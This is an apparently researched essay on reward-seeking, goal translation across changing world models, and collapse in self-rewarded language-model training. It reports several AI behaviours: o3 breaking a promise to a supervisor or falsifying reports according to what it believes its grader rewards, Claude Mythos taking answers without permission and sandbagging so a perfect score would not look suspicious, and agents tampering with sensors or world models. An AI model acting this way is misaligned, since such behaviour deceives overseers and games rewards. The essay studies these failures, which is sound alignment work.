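Training puts some pressure in that direction. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the resulting behaviour gets the pattern selected. A desire for reward therefore does well in any task where the agent can work out what earns reward. A desire to do what the designers intended does equally well unless the reward is mistaken, in which case training penalises it.

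Motives other than reward-seeking could also do well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no extra reasoning to connect it to reward, but argues that the same properties make several related motives plausible. Theory alone therefore doesn't determine what a trained agent will value.

### Experiments with language models

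Africa and Ting tested what happens when a language model controls its own reward. They trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on summarising news, simple arithmetic and judging whether film reviews were positive. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

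On summaries, the model rewarded by its own grades soon earned a reward of about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. A model trained on the outside measure, without grading itself, reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they didn't affect the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they did.

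Training reinforced high grades, so the models gave more of them, which explains this result without assuming foresight. The grades are also only output, so they don't show that the models had lost the ability to tell a good summary from a bad one. One model still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) comes closer to testing what training makes a model value. The researchers studied OpenAI's o3 at four stages of reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities, without safety training. They tested whether the model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

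The researchers trained copies of each version of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents, because a model told directly what the grader wants might suspect a test. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who insist on honesty. The documents for another copy swapped these preferences. Describing only the grader's preference would have left the result ambiguous, because the model might infer that everyone else shared it.

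Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

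A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the late version followed the grader more than the early one did, while behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

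To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please company leaders, then tried to identify whom each model was trained to please. The method mostly worked, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. It also distinguished models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. One of these models shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

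*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work by the same researchers, describes a late version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found that reinforcement learning made a model follow hints about reward more and direct instructions less. It also reports that reasoning about reward increased when researchers gave safety-trained models further capabilities training, though they didn't study this in depth.

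These results support part of Bengio and colleagues' argument. Reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts will earn reward, and this dependence can grow as training continues. But the models were producing outputs to satisfy a grader, which is different from seizing control of one.

The case closest to tampering that Højmark and colleagues cite comes from Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos. The model obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This resembles the concealment that Bengio and colleagues predict, and it required an accurate picture of the people who might check.

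The measure used by Højmark and colleagues also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. The difference matters for self-deception because a model protecting another goal would judge a blurred view of the world by that goal, and would reject it for the same reason as Hibbard's agent. A model that values approval for its own sake might accept the blurred view, but only if its own impression of success produced the approval. In the o3 experiments, the grader judged the model's output, so blurring the model's internal state would not have changed the grader's standards.

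## Carrying a goal over to a changed world model

Hibbard, like Everitt and colleagues, wants an agent to judge its future by its present world model. That advice no longer helps once evidence shows that the model is wrong. The agent then needs a better model, and its goal may refer to things that the better model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of states and objects that a model uses to describe the world.

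For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its utility function has nothing to apply to.

When its world model changes, the agent has to reinterpret its goal, and there may be several ways to do so. It could choose the interpretation under which it is already doing well, even if all its beliefs about the world are true. It could also choose the new model itself based on the score it would get.

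### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc uses models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the model receives the agent's action, moves to a new state and produces an observation. A matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states under action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model, and 1 marks the new one.

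The goal is a utility function $U$ on the old states. To score a new state, the agent needs to know which old states it corresponds to, so the translation φ runs from the new model to the old one. (This φ is not the state map Φ.) It gives each new state $s$ a probability distribution over the old states $k$, and the new state's utility is the average

$$(U\circ\varphi)(s)=\sum_k \varphi(k\mid s)\,U(k)$$

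De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. This would prevent the problem in the previous section, where an agent's reward changed from 0.9 to 0.1 because a new model had the same two probabilities in the opposite order. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match their states exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to an exact match.

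The method also uses a second map, from the old states to the new ones, which De Blanc writes as $\varphi^{-1}$ although it needn't be a true inverse. As in bisimulation, each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The matrix $\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi$ should therefore be close to $T_1^x$. Both models should also predict the same observations, so $A_0\varphi$ should be close to $A_1$. The same requirements apply in the other direction.

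The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

This is zero if the approximation $Q$ matches the true distribution $P$. If one outcome is certain, it equals $-\ln$ of the probability that $Q$ gives that outcome, so it is infinite if $Q$ rules the outcome out. De Blanc adds up the divergences for all the states and actions and looks for the pair of maps with the lowest total. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in the observation terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version here follows the paper's text.)

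### The corridor with a fifth cell

De Blanc's example also has a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. This robot can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than it thought.

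A simple search from random starting points found several different solutions. In the best of ten runs, φ gave each new cell these probabilities of corresponding to each old one:

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end cells correspond to the old end cells, new cell 2 to old cell 2, and new cell 4 to old cell 3. The new middle cell is split about evenly between old cells 2 and 3. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the robot goes to the right end.

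The match can't be perfect, because the ends are three steps apart in one model and four in the other. A step right from the new middle cell always leads to new cell 4, but predicting that step through the old model gives new cell 4 a probability of only about 0.36, which adds 1.02 to the total divergence.

### What happens if utility enters the choice

De Blanc's criterion compares transitions and observations, and contains no utility term. The maps would be the same if the robot's goal were the left end, so an interpretation can't gain an advantage in the translation by making the robot's situation look good.

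Suppose the robot is in new cell 4, and a locked door keeps it from the right end. It would benefit if φ sent cell 4 to the old goal with some probability δ and to old cell 3 otherwise, because its score would then be δ. With the rest of both maps held fixed, this makes two of the model's predictions worse. The old model would predict a view of the right end from cell 4 with probability δ, but the robot sees neither end from there. A step left from the old right end should lead to old cell 3, but now does so with probability only $1-\delta$. Each error adds $-\ln(1-\delta)$ to the divergence, and the changes in the remaining terms nearly cancel.

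If the agent gave its own score a weight $w$ when choosing the translation, it would maximise

$$w\delta+2\ln(1-\delta)$$

The best choice is $\delta = 0$ for weights $w$ up to 2, and $\delta = 1 - 2/w$ above that. With a weight of 4, the robot counts cell 4 as half a success, and with a weight of 20, it scores 0.9 without moving.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter finds the choice of Kullback-Leibler divergence unmotivated and points out that it isn't symmetric. With this choice, the penalty has no upper limit, so the robot can never count cell 4 as a complete success, however large $w$ is. Total variation distance, a common alternative, can't exceed 1 and would add only about 2δ to the total, so any weight above 2 would push δ to 1.

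Utility could also influence the translation through the search. De Blanc kept the solution with the lowest divergence. An agent that instead kept the highest-utility solution from several runs would be choosing a convenient translation, even though the criterion itself ignored utility.

### Moving to a coarser model

De Blanc assumes that the agent changes models because it believes the new one is more accurate, and the method doesn't check this. The criterion treats the two models alike, so the same pair of maps also serves an agent that moves from five cells to four. Suppose this agent's goal is to stand in cell 4 of the five. De Blanc reports the result of translating from five cells to four and back, which gives the following scores:

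| Actual cell | Score in the five-cell model | Score after moving to four cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.355 |
| 4 (the goal) | 1 | 0.715 |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 0 | 0 |

A robot stuck in cell 3 raises its score by 0.355 by adopting the coarser model, and a robot that has reached its goal lowers its score by 0.285. The translation averages the old utilities, so it never values a merged state above its best member. But the stuck robot still gains score it hasn't earned, because the weights in that average come from the structure of the models and ignore what the robot knows about its position.

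De Blanc's method therefore keeps an agent from translating its goal in a self-serving way, but the agent could still choose its model that way. To prevent this, the agent also needs a rule like Hibbard's, under which it selects models by how well they explain its history.

In practice, de Blanc would have programmers specify a family of ontologies and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. The agent would then have no influence over the translation, but the programmers would have to anticipate every ontology it might need. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's possible actions and observations never change. Another commenter in the forum discussion thought it was too early for any specific algorithm, given how many philosophical problems remain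 unsolved.

### Goals that need no translation

An agent whose utility depends only on its observations doesn't face an ontological crisis, because its possible observations stay the same when its model changes. It therefore can't raise its score by choosing a convenient translation of its goal into the new model. De Blanc mentions AIXI, Hutter's idealised universal agent, which maximises a reward that it receives as an input. He rejects this solution because designers care about the world, and the agent may manipulate a signal that only stands in for it, for example by tampering with its sensors.

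Designers could also write the agent's goal and initial probabilities in one ontology that it never abandons. If its observations don't fit, the agent either grows more confused or finds a way to describe them in the original terms. The four-cell robot, for example, might decide that one of its steps sometimes fails. The utility function still applies without reinterpretation, but its terms may no longer refer to what the designers had in mind. An agent restricted to classical physics might explain quantum experiments with an elaborate system of imaginary atoms, and then try to control the temperature of those atoms.

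A more flexible version gives each hypothesis about the world its own states, together with a map from those states to the original ontology. The map must respect the transitions the original model allows, and each state gets the reward of the original state it maps to. This resembles de Blanc's $U\circ\varphi$, except that the designers fix all the maps in advance. Evidence updates the probability of each hypothesis and its map as a pair, and utility does not affect this update.

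However, two hypotheses can predict exactly the same observations but imply different things about the world. Suppose one implies that the robot has reached its goal, the other implies that it hasn't, and the designers gave them equal probability. No observation will change their relative probabilities, so the robot will keep scoring its situation at 0.5.

### When one concept splits into several

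A more detailed model can also make a goal ambiguous. In model splintering, one situation in a coarse model corresponds to several in a finer one, and features that used to occur together no longer do. For example, one proposal for limiting an AI's power is to penalise it for changing how well it could achieve various other goals. This is a reasonable measure of power in typical situations, but in unusual ones the agent can become more powerful while keeping the measure steady.

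The corridor robot with the painted numbers has the same problem. As long as it sees a 4 only in cell 4, its model doesn't need to distinguish seeing a 4 from being in cell 4. Once it learns that it can hang a picture of a 4 in front of its camera, its goal could mean either one. All its past experience fits both, and hanging the picture takes less effort than walking to the cell.

De Blanc's criterion can still reward the robot for something its designers didn't want. Suppose the robot is in cell 3 with a picture of a 4 over its lens, which is a state in the new model. In the old model, only cell 4 produces that image. If φ sent the new state entirely to old cell 3, the old model would give the camera image zero probability, and the divergence would be infinite. So φ must give old cell 4 some probability, and the robot gets some utility for hanging up a picture. Because the criterion ignores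 utility, the agent can't choose a translation for the utility it gives, but the best match may still give utility for the wrong states.

### What a goal refers to

In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the difficulty arises because people value things they infer from their senses and don't observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. In a mathematical model, such quantities are latent variables. People also want these things to be good in reality, not merely to believe that they are. But the variables belong to a person's model, and the world may not contain anything corresponding to them.

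Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that knows there are no ghosts can't make them happier. If it were free to choose what "ghosts" refers to in its own world model, it could pick something that is already in good condition and count the goal as achieved.

He also imagines an AI that learns what people want by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. If a world includes a mass killing but few of its pictures show it, people may not notice. The AI may then conclude that they object mainly to killings that appear in the news. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions helps only if they can predict the consequences, and their concepts may not cover some of the actions. The AI may make poor predictions if it uses the person's model, but its own model may lack the variables that the person values.

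This standard for translations rules out scoring a goal by someone's estimate of success, a practice that allows many convenient interpretations. But it doesn't give the AI a way to find the right variable in its own model.

### Keeping the old value by default

How people deal with such discoveries offers some guidance. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule: if X turns out to consist of Y, value Y as you valued X. Suppose people valued warmth in the world for its own sake, and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this rule, they would continue to value warm things rather than conclude that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it. According to the article, this involves no self-deception, because moving particles are what heat is.

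Both responses are consistent, because neither someone who has stopped valuing warmth nor someone who values the motion of particles wants to switch to the other's values. The case for the default therefore rests on intuition, mainly that it makes little sense to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

Arbital also suggests asking what a person would have valued if they had always known the truth. This gives some protection against convenient translations, since a designer who had always known about pictures of the number 4 would hardly have accepted one as a substitute for cell 4. But applying the test takes judgement, and an agent would judge poorly if it gained from a particular answer.

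The default can also preserve too much. Arbital gives the example of people who had used a single concept of valuable warmth for both fireplaces and chilli peppers. If both kinds of warmth keep their value, an agent could meet its goal of a warm house by stocking up on peppers.

A goal may also rest on a false theory. Scientists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric, and someone might have come to value caloric itself. Once the theory was rejected, looking for the real thing most like caloric could lead them to electricity. Arbital instead favors returning to the feeling about warmth that they had before they learned the theory. An artificial agent whose programmers wrote "caloric" directly into its utility function has no earlier value of its own to return to, so it would have to consult the programmers' intentions.

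### Representation drift

A goal's meaning can also change gradually. The stored goal stays the same, but continued learning changes the concepts it refers to. Herd, Read and colleagues call this representation drift in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*. For example, someone who protects pets might come to regard cows as pets and protect them too. An AI with the goal of making people happy might start out helpfully and later decide that forcing heroin on them would work better.

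A stored goal can drift even if the agent has no preference for a convenient interpretation. Suppose the corridor robot's encoder outputs $wx$, where $x$ is the robot's position measured from the middle of the corridor. With $w=1$, cell 4 has the latent state 1.5, and the robot stores this number as its goal. If further training changes $w$ to 3, cell 3 now has the latent state 1.5, so the robot walks to cell 3 and stops. A planner avoids this error if it stores the goal as an image and encodes it again after each round of training, although the new encoder may no longer distinguish states whose difference matters for the goal.

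Herd and colleagues distinguish drift from representation hacking, in which an agent deliberately changes its world model so that its goals seem fulfilled. Their example is an agent that values fluffy bunnies and decides that simulating them is easier than looking after real ones.

They argue that protecting an agent against one problem makes the other worse. People's values often survive a change of beliefs because things that serve a goal become valuable in themselves. A Christian who loses their faith may still want to help the poor, even though they first did so for religious reasons. An agent whose values spread this way would cope better with a new ontology, but its values could also spread from real bunnies to simulated ones. Fixing the agent's goals reduces this risk, but then the agent can't use its intelligence to interpret what those goals were meant to achieve.

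Herd and colleagues mention a proposal that no action should produce an expected change in the agent's world model. Ordinary learning would satisfy this rule, since an agent can't predict which way new evidence will move its beliefs. A similar rule for scores would block the move from five cells to four, because the robot in cell 3 can predict that the move will raise its score. They think such rules might work but are complex enough to add risks of their own. They argue from examples and don't test their trade-off in a working system.

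### Concepts that survive a change of model

Some concepts carry over to any model that explains the same observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this happens. They consider two models that give the same probabilities to a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. A natural latent is a variable that meets two conditions:

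- **Mediation:** once its value is known, $X_1$ provides no further information about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough to determine its value.

The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent for two separate portions of it. Either portion is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no further information about the other.

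If one model has a natural latent, any latent variable that satisfies mediation in the other model determines the natural latent's value. The mediating variable must capture everything the two observations have in common, and redundancy makes the natural latent part of what they have in common. Among variables that satisfy mediation, only natural latents have this guarantee. The other model could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent variable, so a variable with this guarantee must be recoverable from each of them.

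The result also holds approximately. If the mediating variable falls short of full mediation by $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, and each observation leaves at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about the concept, then the mediating variable leaves at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

bits of uncertainty about it.

This limits coarsening. Suppose the corridor robot spends equal time in each of the four cells and has two cameras that both read the painted number correctly. The cell number is a natural latent for the two images. If the robot merges cells 3 and 4, it spends half its time in the merged state, which doesn't explain why the cameras always agree on whether the number is 3 or 4. The shortfall in mediation averages 0.5 bits. The information lost about the cell also averages 0.5 bits, which is the most the bound allows. The robot therefore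 can't merge its goal cell with the next cell and still fully explain what its cameras have in common.

The protection holds only while the agent's models have to explain those observations. An agent that chose models for their scores could drop that requirement. The theorem also doesn't prevent sensor tampering. If both cameras face the same picture of a 4, the number in the picture is the natural latent. The theorem doesn't directly cover de Blanc's corridor either, because the four-cell and five-cell models predict different observations.

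Even where a translation exists, the agent has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents must still work out which words refer to which natural latents. *Natural Latents* doesn't measure how many human goals involve these latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on the theory for having too few concrete examples and for connecting the mathematics to them too loosely.

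Many latent variables meet the redundancy condition only in a weaker form. One example comes from a reader's comment on the 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The temperature of a room might affect whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goosebumps. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, and vice versa, but you can't work out the exact temperature from either. This makes temperature a "stochastic" natural latent. If the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature, either one also nearly determines a coarser variable, which is whether the room is above or below that temperature.

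The post included an attempted proof that such a coarser variable exists whenever a stochastic one does, with errors of comparable size. One step was wrong, and its authors couldn't repair it. In August 2026, Lorell used language models to produce a new proof, which was verified with the proof checker Lean. The new proof shows that the total error of the best deterministic variable is at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic variable's total error.

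The multiple was 1,771 at first, so a stochastic latent with an error of 0.01 bits guaranteed a deterministic one with an error of at most 17.7 bits. That limit is too loose to be useful for a variable such as the state of a mirror. Other researchers, also using AI, soon reduced the multiple to below 7, which lowers the limit to 0.07 bits. They also showed that the multiple can't be as low as 2.

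The smaller multiple gives designers more reason to expect that a goal such as keeping the room warm enough for the mirror to stay clear will carry over to a changed model. The result gives no such assurance for a goal of exactly 21 degrees, because neither the mirror nor the skin indicates the temperature that precisely.

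## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

When an agent translates a goal into a new model, it at least starts from a fixed utility function. Some training methods for language models instead compute the reward from the model's own answers, or from its confidence in them, and both change during training.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To make a model better at mathematics, developers usually have it write many solutions and reward those whose final answer matches an answer key. Answer keys take human work, and there may be nobody who can write one for the hardest problems, so researchers have looked for rewards that don't need them.

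### Rewards without an answer key

A common substitute is a majority vote. The model writes $N$ responses to a question, and each response $y_i$ earns

$$r(y_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if its final answer is the most common of the } N\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This reward is based on self-consistency, the agreement among a model's responses to the same question. Agreement is a reasonable guide to correctness at first, because a model's most common answer tends to be right more often than a single response.

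Self-certainty rewards confidence. For a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens to question $x$, it is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and $U$ gives every token the same probability. With a two-token vocabulary, the divergence is 0 for an even prediction, 0.51 for a 90–10 split and 1.61 for a 99–1 split.

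Neither formula uses the right answer. As with a representation-dependent goal, the score comes from the system itself, but here it is calculated from the model's answers and token probabilities, not directly from its internal state.

### Sharpening a wrong majority

Suppose a model gives three different answers to a question with probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and only the second is right. In a large enough sample, the first answer wins the vote, so the average reward is 0.45 and the accuracy is 0.40. If training makes the model give the first answer every time, the reward rises to 1 and the accuracy falls to 0.

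He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how this happens. They start from a standard training objective that adds a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current model. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the best model under that objective gives it

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

and shrinks all the other answers in proportion. With β = 1, repeated rounds change the example as follows:

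| Round | Majority answer (wrong) | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

He and colleagues prove that under majority voting, the model's answers to a question converge on whichever answer won the first vote, which they call sharpening. The proof assumes that the winner never changes and that every update covers at least a minimum fraction of the distance to the best model. To check this, they trained on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per vote. The winning answers started with 7% to 15% of the responses and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps, and none of the winners changed.

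Smaller votes are less predictable. In the example, the right answer would win a vote among 32 responses more than a third of the time, and a few early wins could put it ahead permanently.

Sharpening helps when the model's most common initial answer is right. Suppose the right answer is the most likely one, with probability 0.45, on six questions out of ten, and the other four are like the example. Sharpening every question then raises average accuracy from 0.43 to 0.6, even though accuracy on those four falls to zero.

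### One answer for every question

If nothing else happened, accuracy would level off at 0.6. In long training runs it can collapse instead.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about 7 billion parameters. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 responses to each. They compared this with training on true answers and tested both methods on competition problems outside the training sets.

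On two training sets, with 12,000 and 919 problems, the self-rewarded model did about as well as the one trained on true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it did about as well at first, but peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the other model's final performance. On all three sets, the best self-rewarded model had about twice the original model's accuracy.

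After accuracy peaked on DAPO, it fell sharply while the model's self-reward jumped. The model's output also abruptly diverged from the original model's. By step 1,200, it answered every problem with some incoherent tokens and the final answer 1. The model collapsed similarly on the 12,000-problem set after more than two passes through the data, and a 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed on DAPO.

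Always answering 1 earns the maximum reward, because each vote covers only the responses to one question, and those responses always agree. A model that always answers correctly earns the same reward, so the outcome depends on which behaviour is easier to learn. Always answering 1 has the advantage here, since it takes a single rule that also works on new questions. The constant encoder has the same advantage under a latent prediction loss.

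The sharpening theorem doesn't predict this outcome. Under the theorem, which treats each question separately, the answer that wins at first keeps winning. But a model that drifts towards answering 1 on every question must change the winning answer on most of them. He et al. checked the assumption that questions can be treated separately by training on single problems, where no other question could affect the model's parameters.

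### Five rewards and five declines

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller general-purpose model, on DAPO with five different rewards.

| Reward | What raises it | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Token predictions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Very short responses |
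| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log probability per token | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |

The probability reward favours short responses because each token multiplies the reward by that token's probability, which is below 1. If each token has probability 0.9, a ten-token response gets a reward of 0.35 and a hundred-token response gets 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but then the model can raise its score by padding the response with predictable repetition.

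They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for diverging from the original model and the number of responses per vote. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. A run that combined the most stable settings for majority voting still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Taking the majority vote over more responses didn't help. Runs with 32 responses collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A bigger sample identifies the leading answer more reliably, which also makes the model converge on it faster.

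The choice of model also affected how soon training collapsed. He and colleagues define the collapse step as the point where the vote-based reward matches a truth-based reward for fewer than 1% of responses. By then, nearly every response is wrong but still earns the reward. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models reached this point after 14 to 195 steps. The models that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers.

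In tests by He et al., changing the settings could shift the timing of collapse severalfold, though the models mostly collapsed in the same order. Their conclusion that the model's prior knowledge determines when collapse occurs, "rather than engineering choices", is therefore too strong.

### Why small training sets are safer

Training on 32 or 128 DAPO problems stayed stable for 600 steps, but training on 512 or more collapsed. He et al. repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. In these runs, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

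The reason may be how these methods calculate updates. The update for each response depends on its reward minus the average reward for the same question. Once all the responses agree, this difference is zero and the question stops affecting the model. With a small set of questions, this soon happens for every question. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the responses still disagree, so training continues to favour any rule that produces agreement everywhere.

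Shafayat and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the result of training a model on just 30 competition problems. The model ended up giving a single answer to nearly every problem, but its accuracy on them didn't collapse.

Training on a small set of problems doesn't make the model's majority answers right. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems, choosing ones on which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32. Accuracy on other competition problems still improved, perhaps because sharpening carried over to questions where the model's leading answer was right.

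### Tying the reward to something fixed

Shafayat and colleagues prevented collapse by having the original model vote once on every problem and training on the stored winning answers. A model that always answers 1 then gets no reward on problems with a different stored answer. Training was stable and worked about as well as with changing votes, although the model is still rewarded for matching a stored answer that is wrong.

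They also found that true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to show when to stop training. Training on only the easiest third of the problems avoided collapse for three passes through the data.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) uses the model's answers to a rephrased question to supervise its answers to the original, and reports more stable training. A model that always answers 0 would still earn the full reward, because its answers to both versions would match. Rephrasing therefore makes training less likely to reach this useless solution but doesn't eliminate it, as with a stop-gradient. Another version of the method takes its supervision from outside the model being trained, and stayed stable on two datasets where three self-rewarding methods collapsed.

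Another approach adds a term for exploration, which keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong this term has to be. In their simplest case, a response's reward is the probability that another response agrees with it, and a term with weight $c$ pulls all $n$ answers towards equal probability. The model commits to its initial leading answer if $c$ is below $1/n$, and spreads its answers evenly if $c$ is above

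$$\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$$

With the three answers from the earlier example, these limits are 0.333 and 0.375. At $c=0.3$, the wrong majority answer settles at a probability of 0.72 and the right one at 0.14. Above 0.375, each answer ends up with a third of the probability, so accuracy is 0.33, above 0 but below the 0.40 before training. Hwang and Hwang prove that this kind of exploration, which treats all answers alike, never changes their order by probability, so it can't correct a wrong majority.

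Exploration can still keep the right answer among a model's responses, where another method can select it. In a test on competition mathematics, a bonus for rare answers raised the chance that at least one of 32 responses was right, but lowered the accuracy of single responses.

He and colleagues see more promise in rewards from outside the model, such as running a program against tests or submitting a proof to a proof checker. These checks don't get weaker as the model changes. The team tested an intermediate case using Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own expressions, and the result of that check was the reward. Checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic, although finding one is hard.

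Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checking, and its verdicts became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. Rewarding the model's own verdicts worked much better than rewarding trajectory-level confidence. A version of the model trained to follow instructions improved from above 60% accuracy to above 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the version without that training succeeded with only one.

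Countdown shows that self-judgement can work when checking is easy. It is weaker evidence for independent checks, because the same model produced and judged the answers. Self-judgement can fail when quality is harder to check, as it did when Africa and Ting's self-grading models gave their own poor summaries inflated marks.

### Different models, different results

Not all models show the early gains. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting and self-certainty on several models using 1,024 training problems. Majority voting led to lasting improvement on mathematics and science only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra mathematical training. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose.

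Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested in one study, but it was one of the two most stable rewards in He and colleagues' comparison. The studies used different models, data and training settings, and He and colleagues tuned each reward separately, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

Earlier training can change the result. Rahman and colleagues trained the basic version of the Llama model on 43,500 worked solutions that included the reasoning. Majority voting then produced modest gains, and larger ones when they first trained the model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect. This fits He and colleagues' view that self-agreement mostly amplifies abilities a model already has.

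### Whether the model's internal picture collapsed

In all these experiments, collapse means that the model's final answers stopped depending on the question. This could happen because the model's internal states no longer differ between questions, which would be coarsening. The internal states could also remain distinct while the model learns to give the same answer to every question.

Rahman and colleagues print two responses that favour the second explanation, at least for one model. At step 846, the collapsed Qwen2.5-3B received a question about dissolving sucrose in water and worked out the correct mass, 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward. In a similar case in *Co-rewarding*, a model trained by majority vote reasons correctly and then answers 0.

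The model could not have written those solutions unless it still represented the difference between sucrose and a wheel. But these are only a few chosen examples, and the incoherent text from Shafayat and colleagues' model is consistent with either explanation.

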